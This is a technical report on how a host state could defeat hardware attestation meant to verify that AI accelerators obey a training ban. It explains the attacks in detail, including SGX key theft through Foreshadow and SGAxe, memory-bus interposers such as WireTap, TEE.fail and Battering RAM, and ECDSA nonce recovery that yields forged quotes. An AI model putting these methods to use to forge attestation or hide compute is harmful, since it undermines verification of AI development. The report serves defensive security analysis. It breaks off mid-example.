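# Physical and Side-Channel Attacks on AI Accelerator Attestation by States

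## What accelerator attestation proves, and who might want to defeat it

Attestation lets a computer chip produce a signed statement of what it is and what software or data it has loaded, so that someone far away can check both. Chip makers built it for cloud computing. A company that rents a server cannot inspect the machine in person, but wants evidence that it runs the company's own program and hides it from the cloud provider's staff. AMD and Intel offer attestation on their server processors (CPUs). Nvidia offers it on the graphics processors (GPUs), also known as AI accelerators, that do most of the computing for large AI models.

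Governments could use the same technique to check on each other. Suppose an agreement permitted inference (running a finished AI model to answer queries) but banned training (the computation that produces a new model). Data centers could then send signed statements as evidence of what their chips are doing. The host state is the government that controls the hardware and the territory it is on. The verifier is the other state, or an inspection body, that relies on the statements.

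*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) grew out of a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. It argues that governments making such an agreement would need mechanisms that neither side can evade. It also notes that most work on chip security tries to protect a chip's user from outsiders, whereas here the user may be the attacker.

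### From a fused secret to a signed report

The verifier can't trust an unsigned claim, because the host could have forged it. The claim must be signed with a key that exists only inside the chip, and the verifier needs a reason to believe that the key is there.

AMD's version of this is well documented. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer on the attestation system of AMD's server processors, trace it back to the factory, where AMD burns a secret into tiny fuses in each processor. This is the chip's root seed. A small separate processor on the same piece of silicon, the AMD Secure Processor, starts up before the main cores and derives from the root seed an attestation key, the secret key that signs the chip's statements. The derivation is a one-way function of two inputs:

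attestation key = F(root seed, firmware versions)

Firmware is the low-level software the manufacturer supplies for the chip. Its version numbers go into the function that derives the processor's key, so the key changes with every security update, and someone who learns the key for one version cannot work out the key for another.

Next comes the question of what the machine has loaded. SEV-SNP protects a confidential virtual machine, a whole virtual machine that runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a hardware-isolated area meant to stay protected even when the machine's operator is hostile. As the host loads the virtual machine's first contents, page by page, the Secure Processor hashes them. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of some data that comes out completely different if a single bit of the data changes. Each step folds in the result of the step before:

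new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page, its address, its type, its permissions)

The last digest is the measurement. Loading the right pages in the wrong order or at the wrong address changes it. In a typical launch, the measurement covers the boot firmware, the operating-system kernel, the initial file system and the processor's starting state. It doesn't cover files that the virtual machine opens later, which is a serious omission for AI because a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are among those files.

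The verifier then sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The virtual machine puts the number into a 64-byte field that it can fill with any data and requests an attestation report, which Intel calls a quote. The report is about a kilobyte long and contains the measurement, the 64 bytes, the firmware versions, some configuration flags and an identifier for the chip, all signed with the attestation key. An old report from when everything was in order fails because it contains the wrong number.

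The verifier also checks the report's signature. AMD keeps a root signing key offline in protected hardware, uses it to sign a key for each processor family, and uses the family key to sign a certificate for each chip's attestation key. The verifier follows this chain of signatures from its own stored copy of AMD's root, checks AMD's list of revoked certificates, and only then reads the report's contents. A valid signature by itself shows only that a genuine AMD chip produced the report.

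Nvidia's attestation scheme differs from Intel's in its details. According to Nvidia's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), Nvidia burns an identity key into each H100 GPU and destroys all other copies during manufacture. At every full reset, the GPU generates an attestation key and certifies it with the identity key.

Attestation does not show that the software is trustworthy. Asad and colleagues write that the measurement "is identity, not behavior." A virtual machine with a back door still gets a valid report, with a measurement that covers the back door. The verifier therefore has to know beforehand which measurements are acceptable. In practice, this means that both states have to read the source code and build it themselves, and their builds have to match byte for byte.

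### A server declared for inference

Take one server in the host state. The two sides have agreed that it may run a particular model, whose weights have the hash W, and the verifier wants to know that the server's GPUs hold those weights. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built a working system close to this on an Intel processor with TDX, Intel's counterpart to SEV-SNP, and an Nvidia H100. Adapted to the treaty case, it runs like this:

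1. The verifier sends a challenge and names the operation it expects, inference with model W.
2. The host starts a confidential virtual machine from the software image both sides approved, and the CPU measures the image as it loads.
3. The virtual machine requests the GPU's own attestation, which covers the GPU's firmware and whether its protected mode is on.
4. The virtual machine reads the weights from a disk that the host controls, hashes them inside protected memory, and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link.
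5. It runs the queries, then combines the hashes of the model, inputs and outputs with the GPU's attestation and the challenge. The CPU authenticates this bundle and a special Intel program, the quoting enclave, signs it as a quote.
6. The verifier checks the quote against Intel's certificates and the GPU's attestation against Nvidia's, compares the measurement with the approved image, and looks for W.

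The GPU's attestation describes its own configuration and includes nothing about the weights. The weight hash W comes from software in the virtual machine, and the CPU signs it. To conclude that "these GPUs hold the agreed weights," the verifier must therefore combine evidence from two chips made by two companies. If the CPU's evidence is false, the GPU's does little to support that conclusion. TEE.fail, an attack on server processors published in October 2025, exploited this dependence. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers' explanation that Nvidia's scheme uses the CPU's confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor, so breaking the CPU's protection also "breaks GPU attestation."

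Chantasantitam and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 11 percent for common operations, which makes the system practical enough, and they checked the protocol with a formal verification tool. But the proof holds under a threat model that excludes interposers on the memory bus and the physical swapping of GPUs, both of which a host with physical access to the hardware can attempt.

For the verifier's conclusion to be true, each of the following has to be honest, in the sense of doing what its documentation promises:

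- The CPU, including its secure processor or quoting enclave. It must measure what was really loaded, keep the host out of the virtual machine's memory, and sign nothing else.
- The software in the confidential virtual machine. It must send the GPU the same weights it hashed. This is the one part that both states can read line by line.
- The GPU and its firmware. Nvidia writes and signs all of the firmware, and outsiders know rather little about it. The analysts behind *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found that the GPU's kernel module was the only open-source part of the system, and for components they could not test they offered reasoned speculation.
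- The manufacturers, who must give each chip a secret nobody else holds, guard their root signing keys and certify only genuine chips.

The last item can concern both the verifier and the host state. Whoever holds a manufacturer's root key can certify a chip that does not exist, and a host state may well worry about a manufacturer that answers to the verifier's government.

Even when nothing has been compromised, a quote shows only that this server ran the agreed model at the time of the challenge, so the verifier has to keep issuing challenges at moments the host cannot predict. The quote also does not cover machines the host never declared.

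### Four kinds of attack

A side channel is information that a device leaks through its physical behavior or memory traffic rather than through its intended outputs. Timing, power draw and the order in which a program accesses memory can all reveal information. An important side channel in server chips comes from deterministic memory encryption, which many of them use. It turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext every time, so an observer who cannot decrypt a value can still notice when it reappears.

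Fault injection means disturbing a chip's voltage, clock or circuits to cause an error that helps the attacker. The classic target is a security check, such as the verification of a firmware signature. If the disturbance comes at the right moment, the chip may skip the check and continue as if it had passed.

An interposer is a circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. A passive interposer only reads the traffic between them, while an active one can also alter it, for example by changing addresses so that the processor writes to one place and reads from another.

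Firmware rollback means returning a chip to older, flawed firmware in order to exploit the flaw. AMD lists it among the threats SEV-SNP addresses. The defense consists partly of including version numbers in the key derivation and setting a minimum version below which the chip cannot be rolled back, but the verifier also has to refuse reports from versions with known holes. An attacker who obtains the chip's root seed can defeat this defense by computing the attestation key for any firmware version, including the newest. Asad and colleagues note that researchers have extracted the seed from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors through a chain of firmware flaws.

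### Stealing a key, or corrupting one machine

Any of these attacks can lead to one of two results, and a verifier should care which.

An attacker who steals an attestation key can forge reports without the chip. Software on an ordinary computer can fill in a report with the approved measurement, the right challenge and the hash W, then sign it. The certificate chain checks out because the key is genuine. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a copied private key could be used "to report false information." Meanwhile, the real server can train whatever its owner likes. The attacker doesn't need the equipment used in the theft again, so an inspector who opens the server a month later may find nothing unusual.

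The number of servers a host can hide with one stolen key depends on whether the verifier tracks individual chips. Suppose a host has declared 1,000 servers and wants to divert 200 of them. If the verifier matches every report to a chip identifier on an inventory, the host needs 200 CPU keys, one for each diverted server. If the verifier accepts any valid signature, one key may be enough for all 200. AMD offers cloud companies an alternative signing key whose certificates omit the chip's identity, because some providers dislike having their processors fingerprinted. That is reasonable in commerce, but using such keys in arms control would remove the verifier's best means of containing a theft. The scheme in the worked example also requires GPU attestations, but a host with many genuine GPUs can easily supply them.

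An attacker who corrupts a single machine leaves the key in the chip. The chip signs a report that is correct according to its own measurements, but the attacker makes the machine behave differently from what the report describes. Battering RAM, an attack on Intel and AMD servers published in 2025, does this with an interposer that behaves normally while the machine starts up and runs its checks. Then, as the researchers told The Hacker News (2025), "with just a flip of a switch, our interposer turns malicious" and redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls. To corrupt 200 servers this way, an attacker must build 200 interposers and keep them in place, where an inspector might see them.

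Corrupting a machine and stealing keys are not entirely separate, because an attacker can steal keys from a corrupted machine. Intel acknowledges in its notice on Battering RAM and a related attack, WireTap, that an attacker can use either one against assets protected by SGX, an older Intel TEE, including Intel's attestation keys.

### What the manufacturers promise

The cloud threat model assumes that the operator may attack through software. The operator may control the hypervisor (the program that runs and schedules virtual machines), read and write any of the host's memory, pause the customer's virtual machine and give it false information about its environment. SEV-SNP's designers made these assumptions. Asad and colleagues find the model odd because the company that runs the hypervisor usually also owns the building, yet the model assumes that this company will leave the chip and the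 memory bus alone.

Manufacturers have been fairly open about which attacks their protections exclude. AMD's 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP lists offline analysis of memory chips among the attacks the technology can block, but places attacks on the memory bus of a running machine out of scope because they are "very complex" and require "a significant level of local access and resources." The wording of that exclusion concerns attacks that alter memory. After TEE.fail showed that listening to the bus was enough to defeat the protection, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) applied the exclusion to physical attacks generally, and AMD announced no plans for a fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) gives the same answer to Battering RAM. AMD takes a similar position on side channels. Its *TDXRay* notice responds to research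 that traced the memory accesses of confidential virtual machines, and describes all the techniques in that research as known and out of scope.

Intel's position is much the same. Its notice on WireTap and Battering RAM treats such attacks as outside the scope of its memory encryption, because the encryption provides "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities." Intel therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a security flaw. It does recommend an integrity-checking mode on newer Xeon processors as additional protection against attacks that redirect addresses. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) does not change the statement that physical attacks are out of scope.

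Nvidia promises more than the CPU makers do. The H100 white paper lists "basic physical attacks" among the threats it covers and sets the goal that interposers on buses such as PCIe, which connects the GPU to the CPU, and DDR, which connects the CPU to its memory, "cannot leak data or code." Its out-of-scope list contains only "Sophisticated Physical attacks" and denial of service, and doesn't define the line between basic and sophisticated. The DDR goal is doubtful because the CPU makers decline to defend that bus, and Nertney explains elsewhere in the paper that data in the server's main memory depends on their protections. Nvidia's current marketing page *What Is Confidential Computing?* goes further, promising a hardware-backed guarantee that sensitive data is never exposed to the infrastructure operator or "to any privileged insider," which surely includes a technician with an interposer.

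The security writer Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, thinks it is unreasonable to exclude physical attacks from the threat model. He acknowledges that the new attacks require physical access, "but that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to ..." Asad and colleagues hold instead that the new attacks confirm the decision to exclude physical attacks, because only the building's owner can deal with them. Their view is defensible for a bank that rents servers from a large American cloud company, because the bank has a contract, the provider has guards and a reputation, and an engineer who secretly installs a circuit board in a server is committing a crime against both.

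Intel gives relying parties similar advice. They "should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting," and platform owners can help by showing which chips are theirs. Learning that a chip sits in a well-guarded building gives a cloud customer some assurance. A verifier gets no such assurance if the building belongs to the host state, because that state is the potential attacker.

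AMD has begun to address some physical attacks. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that needs physical access and falls outside the threat model, but AMD released fixes for it in December 2025. AMD's newer firmware also checks at startup for memory modules that misreport their size, and attestation reports include the result. For its EPYC 9006 processors, AMD advertises "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" without saying what they are. However, DDRop, a 2026 attack on current Intel and AMD systems, uses an interposer that costs under $200 to build, according to The Hacker News. That seems inconsistent with the "significant level of local access and resources" AMD described in 2020.

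### The host state as attacker

A host state runs the software and owns the building, two roles that the cloud model separates. It already has physical access to the servers and can order the technicians to help. KU Leuven, the university of several of Battering RAM's authors, said that maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance, for example, might gain access to a server's motherboard and carry out the attack without a trace.

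A state has laboratories or can pay for them. O'Gara and colleagues observe that scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can add or remove material on a finished chip, are getting cheaper. Chip manufacturers need this equipment to find out why chips fail, so a country with a semiconductor industry already has people who know how to use it.

A state can also practice invasive attacks on spare chips. Data-center GPUs are commercial products, and a government that runs a hall full of them can set aside fifty to destroy. An attack that ruins nine chips out of ten is useless to a thief with one stolen server, but a state's engineers can learn from the failures what they need for their first attempt on a declared machine. No cloud customer's data is worth that much trouble, though a secret training run that brings an economic or military lead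 might be.

A host state holds back because it does not want to be caught. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale of adversarial settings from Aarne and colleagues (2024). Minimally adversarial attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery, covertly adversarial attackers spend substantial resources but still want to stay hidden, and openly adversarial attackers spend very large sums and do not mind being discovered. A state that has decided to break an agreement publicly does not need to forge anything, because it can switch off the servers or stop answering challenges. Attestation cannot prevent this, and the verifier should treat a missing response as a failed check.

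Forged attestation is useful to a state that wants to keep the benefits of the agreement while secretly carrying out a training run that violates it. Money is a minor obstacle for such a state, which would care more about how many machines it must physically access, whether the attack equipment has to stay in place, and what an inspector would find on opening the machines.

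## Intel SGX: memory protection and the loss of attestation keys, 2018 to 2024

Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX) has the longest public record of attacks of any deployed attestation system. Intel introduced it in PC processors in 2015. A program can use it to set aside an enclave, a protected region of memory that even the operating system cannot read. Researchers have since published many attacks, most of which leak information about a single enclave. A treaty verifier should worry about the ones that reached the attestation key or came close to the secrets behind it. Those attacks also matter for newer servers that use Intel TDX, because the quoting enclave that signs TDX quotes is an SGX enclave.

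### How the attestation key ends up on the host's disk

An SGX processor leaves the factory with two random secrets. Intel keeps a copy of one, the root provisioning key, but not of the other, the root seal key. *SGAxe*, by van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin, describes how the processor uses the provisioning key to prove to Intel's servers that it is genuine, and obtains an attestation key in return. One of Intel's own enclaves then encrypts the attestation key, a step SGX calls sealing, and passes the result to the operating system, which stores it on disk. The processor derives the sealing key from the root seal key, the version of its microcode (the updatable low-level instructions inside the processor) and the identity of the enclave's author.

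The host therefore already holds the attestation key in encrypted form. To read it, the host needs only the sealing key, which must be in the quoting enclave's memory unencrypted for a moment while the enclave decrypts its storage.

### Foreshadow

Processors save time by running instructions before checking whether they are allowed, then discarding the results if they are not. Foreshadow, an attack published in August 2018, exploited this. The attacker marks a page of enclave memory as absent and then tries to read it. The read fails, but if the data is in the processor's fastest cache, where it is unencrypted, the processor has already passed it to the next instructions. Those instructions use a byte of the data to select which of 256 memory slots to load. The processor discards their results, but the slot stays in the cache, and the attacker identifies it, and therefore the byte, by timing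 a read of each slot.

The Foreshadow attack needs no physical access. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow*, ran the basic version from an ordinary user program. An attacker who controls the operating system can mount a stronger attack, because SGX lets the operating system swap enclave pages in and out of protected memory, and swapping a page in leaves a decrypted copy in the cache. This works even if the enclave never runs, so an enclave with no bugs is still exposed. The team extracted the sealing key from Intel's quoting enclave, used it to unseal the attestation key, and signed counterfeit quotes that Intel's attestation service accepted.

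According to the discoverers' question-and-answer page for *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018), the flaw affected every SGX-capable Intel Core processor of the time, and an attack would probably leave no trace in the machine's logs. The discoverers first told Intel in January 2018. Intel's repair combined operating-system changes with new microcode that clears the cache.

Intel's original attestation keys used a group signature scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), whose privacy protections made key theft more damaging. Under EPID, a processor signs as a member of a group that can contain millions of chips. In the anonymous mode nobody can tell which member signed, so one stolen key can be used to attest any number of fake machines until Intel revokes it. A linkable mode, which Intel recommends by default, shows when two quotes come from the same key. A treaty verifier has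 no use for anonymity and would prefer Intel's later server scheme. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), an Intel paper that first appeared in 2021, describes a separate Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) for each processor, with its own certificate. The PCK certifies the attestation keys that the quoting enclave creates.

### SGAxe

SGAxe stole attestation keys again in 2020, on a machine with all of Intel's fixes installed. To stop a newer family of leaks, Intel had told operating systems to overwrite the processor's internal buffers whenever they switched between programs. CacheOut, an attack from January 2020, got around this by forcing data out of the cache after the overwrite, which sent the data through a buffer again. SGAxe applied CacheOut to the quoting enclave.

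The attacker again needed control of the operating system but no physical access. The target was a desktop Core i9-9900K with the latest microcode. The researchers switched on a processor feature that is off by default. Intel's rules allowed this, and its attestation server still rated the machine as trusted. They froze the quoting enclave just after it had loaded its sealing key and never resumed it, so no defensive code inside it could run.

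The researchers' readings were noisy, recovering on average 84 percent of the 176 target bytes over five runs. The cipher expands its key into a series of related round keys, so a wrong byte in one round key usually contradicts the next. By checking the round keys against each other, the researchers corrected the errors and recovered the sealing key within seconds on a regular laptop.

The researchers then forged a quote. They wrote "This enclave should not be trusted" in the field for the enclave's hash, and Intel's server returned a status of OK for the quote. They also made a second computer, which had been failing attestation, pass as the first one. A host state that wanted to hide a training server would use much the same method.

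Van Schaik and colleagues reported CacheOut to Intel in October 2019, and Intel scheduled the microcode fix for June 9, 2020. For about eight months, a verifier that required fully patched machines would still have accepted forged quotes from those machines.

### Plundervolt and VoltPillager

Plundervolt (2019) lowered the processor's voltage while an enclave was computing, using a software control that Intel had given operating systems. Too little voltage causes a processor to make arithmetic mistakes. According to defuse.ca's *Risk Analysis of Intel SGX and Other TEEs*, the attack recovered an RSA secret key and an AES key and caused some memory errors in enclaves whose code had no bugs. It did not break remote attestation. According to the same analysis, a well-engineered version could plausibly have done so, since attestation relies on similar cryptography, but nobody showed this. Intel's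 updates let the owner lock the voltage control.

VoltPillager (2021) bypassed that lock through hardware. The attacker opens the machine and connects a cheap device to the motherboard line that carries the processor's commands to its voltage regulator. The attack recovered keys from cryptographic code in enclaves, but it did not extract an attestation key either. Intel considered opening the case to be outside SGX's threat model, so it did not issue a fix.

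Both attacks are weaker evidence than Foreshadow or SGAxe that a host could forge quotes, though voltage faults have reached deeper secrets on AMD's chips. VoltPillager does show that software locks can stop an attacker who only runs code on the machine, but not a host state that can also open the case.

### What Intel does after a key leaks

Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK*, a 2022 study better known as SGX.Fail, regard SGX as the only TEE of its time with a way to recover from a compromise. Intel calls the process TCB recovery, after the trusted computing base, which is everything that has to work correctly for SGX to be secure. It goes roughly like this:

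1. Intel writes microcode that closes the leak and carries a higher security version number.
2. Motherboard makers build the microcode into an update for the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, and test it on each product. The owner installs it.
3. The processor derives new sealing keys, since the version number is one of the inputs. A stolen sealing key does not open anything sealed at the new level.
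4. The processor contacts Intel, proves itself again with its root provisioning key and obtains a new attestation key.
5. Intel's attestation service starts reporting machines at the old level as out of date. The verifier decides whether to reject them.

The fourth step works only if the attacker never got the root provisioning key. Foreshadow and SGAxe extracted only the sealing and attestation keys, which are below the root secrets in the key hierarchy, so Intel could replace them.

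Van Schaik and colleagues tracked BIOS updates from six motherboard vendors after six well-known SGX flaws were published, and found that the vendors took about 52 days to cover half of their product lines. Owners then have to install the updates, usually by hand, and van Schaik and colleagues suspect that many machines never get them.

Intel itself was sometimes slow. After researchers disclosed two flaws in 2022, it first planned the recovery for March 2023, seven months after publication. It then moved the date up to November 2022, but some popular servers and desktops had to wait until January 2023.

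PowerDVD was the only program licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC, and it used SGX to keep the disc keys from the PC's owner. Its maker could not expect film viewers to update their BIOS, so PowerDVD accepted machines that Intel had marked as out of date. Researchers took attestation keys from such a machine and used them to obtain the disc keys. This case is close to the treaty problem, because the hardware is supposed to protect its secrets from the person who holds it.

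The other product was Secret Network, a blockchain that ran private contracts inside enclaves and had a market value of about $150 million. It relied on Intel's ratings, and Intel had not yet started the recovery for the 2022 flaws. The researchers registered their own server, whose enclave received the network's master secret. They then extracted the secret, which decrypted the private state of every contract on the network. Secret Network later shut out vulnerable machines, but its design made the master secret very hard to change, and no update could make the old transactions private again.

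Intel's process suits owners who lose something by running a compromised machine, such as a cloud company that would lose customers if it ignored an update. A host state that has stolen a key gains by delaying the update, and it can plausibly blame the delay on the BIOS update, since these are often late. The verifier can make the stolen key useless by setting a deadline after which it rejects every quote from the old level. But a 52-day deadline would have shut out about half of the product lines in the SGX.Fail sample, through no fault of their owners. A treaty covering a few server models could probably set a stricter deadline.

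A deadline also offers no protection before the flaw becomes public. A state laboratory that finds a leak has no reason to report it, so it can forge quotes until somebody else finds the same leak. Clean quotes that the verifier later receives from the new level do not show which earlier quotes were forged.

Revoking individual keys scaled poorly under EPID, because each attestation took more work as the number of revoked machines grew. Van Schaik and colleagues estimated that publishing keys from about 720,000 machines in one group would make each attestation in that group take about an hour. They put the cost at $36 million, which a wealthy individual could afford and a government could easily afford.

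### Secrets in the fuses

Microcode updates cannot change secrets burned into a chip at the factory. In 2024 the researcher Mark Ermolov reported that he had read SGX root keys out of an inexpensive Intel Gemini Lake Celeron processor. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, he used a debugging mode that Intel opens only to hardware developers under contract. Heise called an attack unlikely in its headline. Lauverjat, writing for a company that sells SGX-based AI services, added in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* that the weakness affected older processors and that the extracted keys were encrypted and unusable.

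The security blog Unmitigated Risk reports that on March 31, 2026, Ermolov extracted the "Global Wrapping Key", which encrypts other keys, from Gemini Lake by running his own microcode. If the report is correct and this key protected the 2024 secrets, those secrets are now readable. The blog gives few details, so the claim needs confirmation. Neither this report nor the earlier one on the 2024 secrets concerns a server processor.

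If someone obtained a chip's root provisioning key, Intel's recovery process would fail for that chip. Intel derives each processor's PCK from its own copy of that key, which is how it issues the certificates, as Johnson and colleagues explain. An attacker with the key could compute the PCK for every version, as with AMD's root seed. The verifier's only remedy would be to stop accepting the chip.

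In a server with several processors, the processors jointly generate random platform keys and register them with Intel. Each processor stores a copy of the platform keys encrypted under its own hardware keys, so an attacker who got one processor's hardware keys could presumably decrypt the platform keys, which identify the whole server.

### The counter tree in client SGX

The attacks described so far took secrets from inside the processor. SGX also has to protect data sent to the memory modules, where a host with the right equipment can read or replace it. Client SGX, the version for PCs, protected this data thoroughly, and none of the attacks above broke that protection.

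Encryption alone doesn't stop the host from replacing an enclave's data with an older version. Suppose an enclave stores the number 100 and later overwrites it with 50. The host can't read either value, but it can copy the first ciphertext and put it back later, and the processor would then decrypt it to 100. An authentication code doesn't prevent this by itself. The code is a short tag, computed with a secret key that only the processor has, which proves that the processor once wrote this data at this address. The old tag is still valid for the old data, so the host can restore both together.

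Client SGX therefore gave each block of memory a counter that goes up with every write, and included the counter in the tag:

tag = MAC(secret key; address, encrypted data, counter)

The counters take up too much space to keep inside the processor, so they are stored in ordinary memory, where the host can put back old counters just as it can put back old data. The solution is to protect the counters with further counters, and those with others, until a single counter is left, which fits on the chip.

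Take a protected memory of four blocks, A, B, C and D, to which the enclave has written 5, 2, 9 and 1 times. The left node holds the counters of A and B, and the right node those of C and D. A top node counts the changes to the left node (7) and to the right node (10). The processor itself keeps the root counter, 17, which counts the changes to the top node. Each node has a tag that includes its own counter from the level above. Now the enclave writes to A once more:

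| Counter | Where it is stored | Before the write | After the write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes to A | Left node, in memory | 5 | 6 |
| Changes to the left node | Top node, in memory | 7 | 8 |
| Changes to the top node | Inside the processor | 17 | 18 |

The host puts back the old version of A with its old tag. The processor fetches the left node, where A's counter is 6, and computes the tag with that value. The old tag used 5, so the two don't match and the processor rejects the data. If the host also puts back the old left node, in which A's counter is 5, that node's tag doesn't match, because it used 7 and the top node now holds 8. If the host restores the old top node as well, its tag doesn't match either, because it used 17 and the processor's own counter, which the host can't reach, is now 18.

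This check requires extra memory accesses. To read A without any protection, the processor fetches one block. With the tree, it fetches three blocks (A, the left node and the top node), and a write has to update all three. Real processors cache recently checked nodes and can stop climbing the tree when they reach one, which avoids some of the extra accesses but not all.

### Why server SGX gave it up

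Client SGX protected little memory, and cloud customers wanted to run whole applications in enclaves. Intel aimed to raise the limit from 512 MB to 1 TB, according to *Poster*, a summary of the TEE.fail work by Chuang, Seto and colleagues.

Johnson and colleagues describe two ways to extend the tree to cover more memory. Intel could store more counters on the chip, but the protected memory grows only in proportion, so going from 512 MB to 1 TB would take 2,048 times as many. Or it could add levels to the tree, each of which multiplies the protected memory by eight. Three more levels would give a factor of only 512, so Intel would need four. Every read that missed the caches could then require up to four more memory accesses than with the old tree. The tree's nodes also take up some of the memory the owner bought.

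For server SGX, Intel dropped the integrity tree, along with the authentication code and the counters, and kept only encryption, which adds a small delay to each memory access. The Intel paper describes this as a trade-off between performance and security. According to its comparison of the two designs, server SGX still offers confidentiality, integrity and replay protection against software attacks. Against hardware attacks, it offers neither integrity nor replay protection, and it protects confidentiality only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once, and not while the system is changing the data.

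Client SGX included counters in its memory encryption, so the same value encrypted differently each time the processor wrote it. Server SGX dropped the counters, which made its encryption deterministic, so the same value written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. WireTap and TEE.fail exploit this with interposers on the memory bus.

To stop software attacks, Intel substituted protections with lower overhead. The main danger was an alias, a second address for the same memory location that avoids SGX's access checks. Server memory has spare bits for error correction, and Intel uses one of them to mark whether a block belongs to SGX. Ordinary software that reads a marked block gets a fixed value, so it can't collect ciphertext. If an enclave reads a block that ordinary software has written, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX. The marker doesn't catch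 aliases when both addresses are inside the protected region, so trusted firmware checks for those at startup. Battering RAM gets past this check because its interposer stays inactive until startup is over.

Intel kept counter-based encryption with integrity and replay protection on one exposed path, the link between two processors in the same server. This protection adds much less overhead on a link than in memory, presumably because each end only has to track the messages in order, while memory needs a separate counter for every block that might be read again months later.

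Verifiers cannot return to the older design, because Intel stopped putting SGX into new consumer processors in 2021. TCB recovery cannot restore it on existing servers either. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine in current processors.

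## WireTap and TEE.fail: stealing keys by watching the memory bus

In the autumn of 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that they could steal Intel attestation keys by using a passive interposer to record the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory. WireTap, published on September 30, works on servers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail, published four weeks later, works on those with DDR5. Both attacks rely on server SGX producing the same ciphertext whenever the same data is written to the same memory address, so they don't require breaking the cipher or obtaining its key. The PC version of SGX used counters to prevent this repetition, but Intel left them out of the server version so that it could protect more memory.

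### Encryption that repeats itself

Intel's server processors encrypt memory with AES-XTS. AES is a standard cipher that turns a 16-byte block of data into 16 bytes of apparent noise under a secret key. XTS is a way of using AES that also mixes in the block's location. To write a block of data P to physical address a, the processor computes

T = AES(K₂, a)

C = AES(K₁, P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here ⊕ is XOR, which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. K₁ and K₂ are secret keys that the processor generates for itself, and C is the ciphertext that travels to the memory module. (The standard also adjusts T for each block's position within a larger unit, which makes no difference to the argument.)

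The result depends only on the two keys, the address and the data. If the processor writes the same P to the same address a under the same keys, C is always the same. A different address gives a different T and therefore a different C. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting the damage from physical attacks, identifies this determinism as a major root cause of TEE.fail.

*From WireTap to TEE.fail*, a technical walk-through of both attacks by He, reports that the researchers repeatedly wrote, changed and restored a value inside an enclave while recording the memory bus. Restoring the value brought back the old ciphertext, and moving it to a different physical address produced a new one.

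XTS began as a standard for encrypting disks, where this property does little harm because someone who steals a disk sees only one ciphertext for each location. Someone connected to the memory bus sees the ciphertext for every version of the data as the program changes it. Intel knew about this difference, and Johnson and colleagues published the caveat in March 2021, four and a half years before WireTap.

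An observer can exploit the repetition without any known data. *CipherGuard* (2025), a paper on a software defense against such attacks, describes a "collision attack" on a common step in cryptographic programs, which swaps two numbers if a secret bit is 1 and leaves them in place if it is 0. Constant-time code writes to the same addresses in the same order either way, so that neither its timing nor the addresses it uses reveal the bit. But the ciphertext on the bus stays the same if the bit is 0, because the program writes back the same values, and changes if the bit is 1, so the observer still learns the bit.

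WireTap and TEE.fail went further with a dictionary attack. The attacker first learns which ciphertext each known value produces, then looks up the ciphertexts that appear while the victim runs. This only works when few values are possible. A 16-byte piece of a random key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to list, so the researchers needed a secret that the processor handles in small pieces.

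### How a one-time number gives away the private key

ECDSA, the signing algorithm in Intel's server attestation, uses such a secret. It works with points on an elliptic curve, where adding two points gives another point on the curve. For a fixed public point G, kG means k copies of G added together. Computing kG from k is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover k from kG when the numbers are large.

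To sign a message whose hash is z with the private key d, the signer picks a random number k that it will use only once, called a nonce, and computes

r = x-coordinate of kG (mod n)

s = k⁻¹ · (z + r·d) (mod n)

Here n is the number of distinct multiples of G, and "mod n" means taking the remainder after dividing by n. The inverse k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 mod n when multiplied by k. The signature is the pair (r, s).

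Someone who has the message and the signature knows z, r and s, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, k and d. If that person also learns k, the equation gives the private key:

d = r⁻¹ · (k·s − z) (mod n)

One signature is enough. The attacker has no trouble obtaining it, because He notes that Intel's server scheme sends quotes unencrypted.

The leak comes from the calculation of kG. Intel's cryptographic library splits k into small digits. For each digit, it takes the matching multiple of G from a table and adds it to a running total. According to He, the digits run from −16 to 16, so each step uses one of only 33 points. The program keeps the point in a temporary variable, whose ciphertext crosses the memory bus when the data leaves the processor's caches.

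He also says the attack targets k instead of d because the private key typically sits in a protected slot and never crosses the bus in readable form. This explanation doesn't fit SGX very well, since the quoting enclave unseals its key into ordinary enclave memory. The better one is probably that the key is too random for a dictionary, while each digit of k has only 33 possible values.

### The theft in small numbers

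This example uses the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2, with coordinates calculated modulo 17, and the starting point G = (5, 1). The multiples of G repeat after 19 steps, so n = 19. The attacker wants to find the signer's private key, d = 6.

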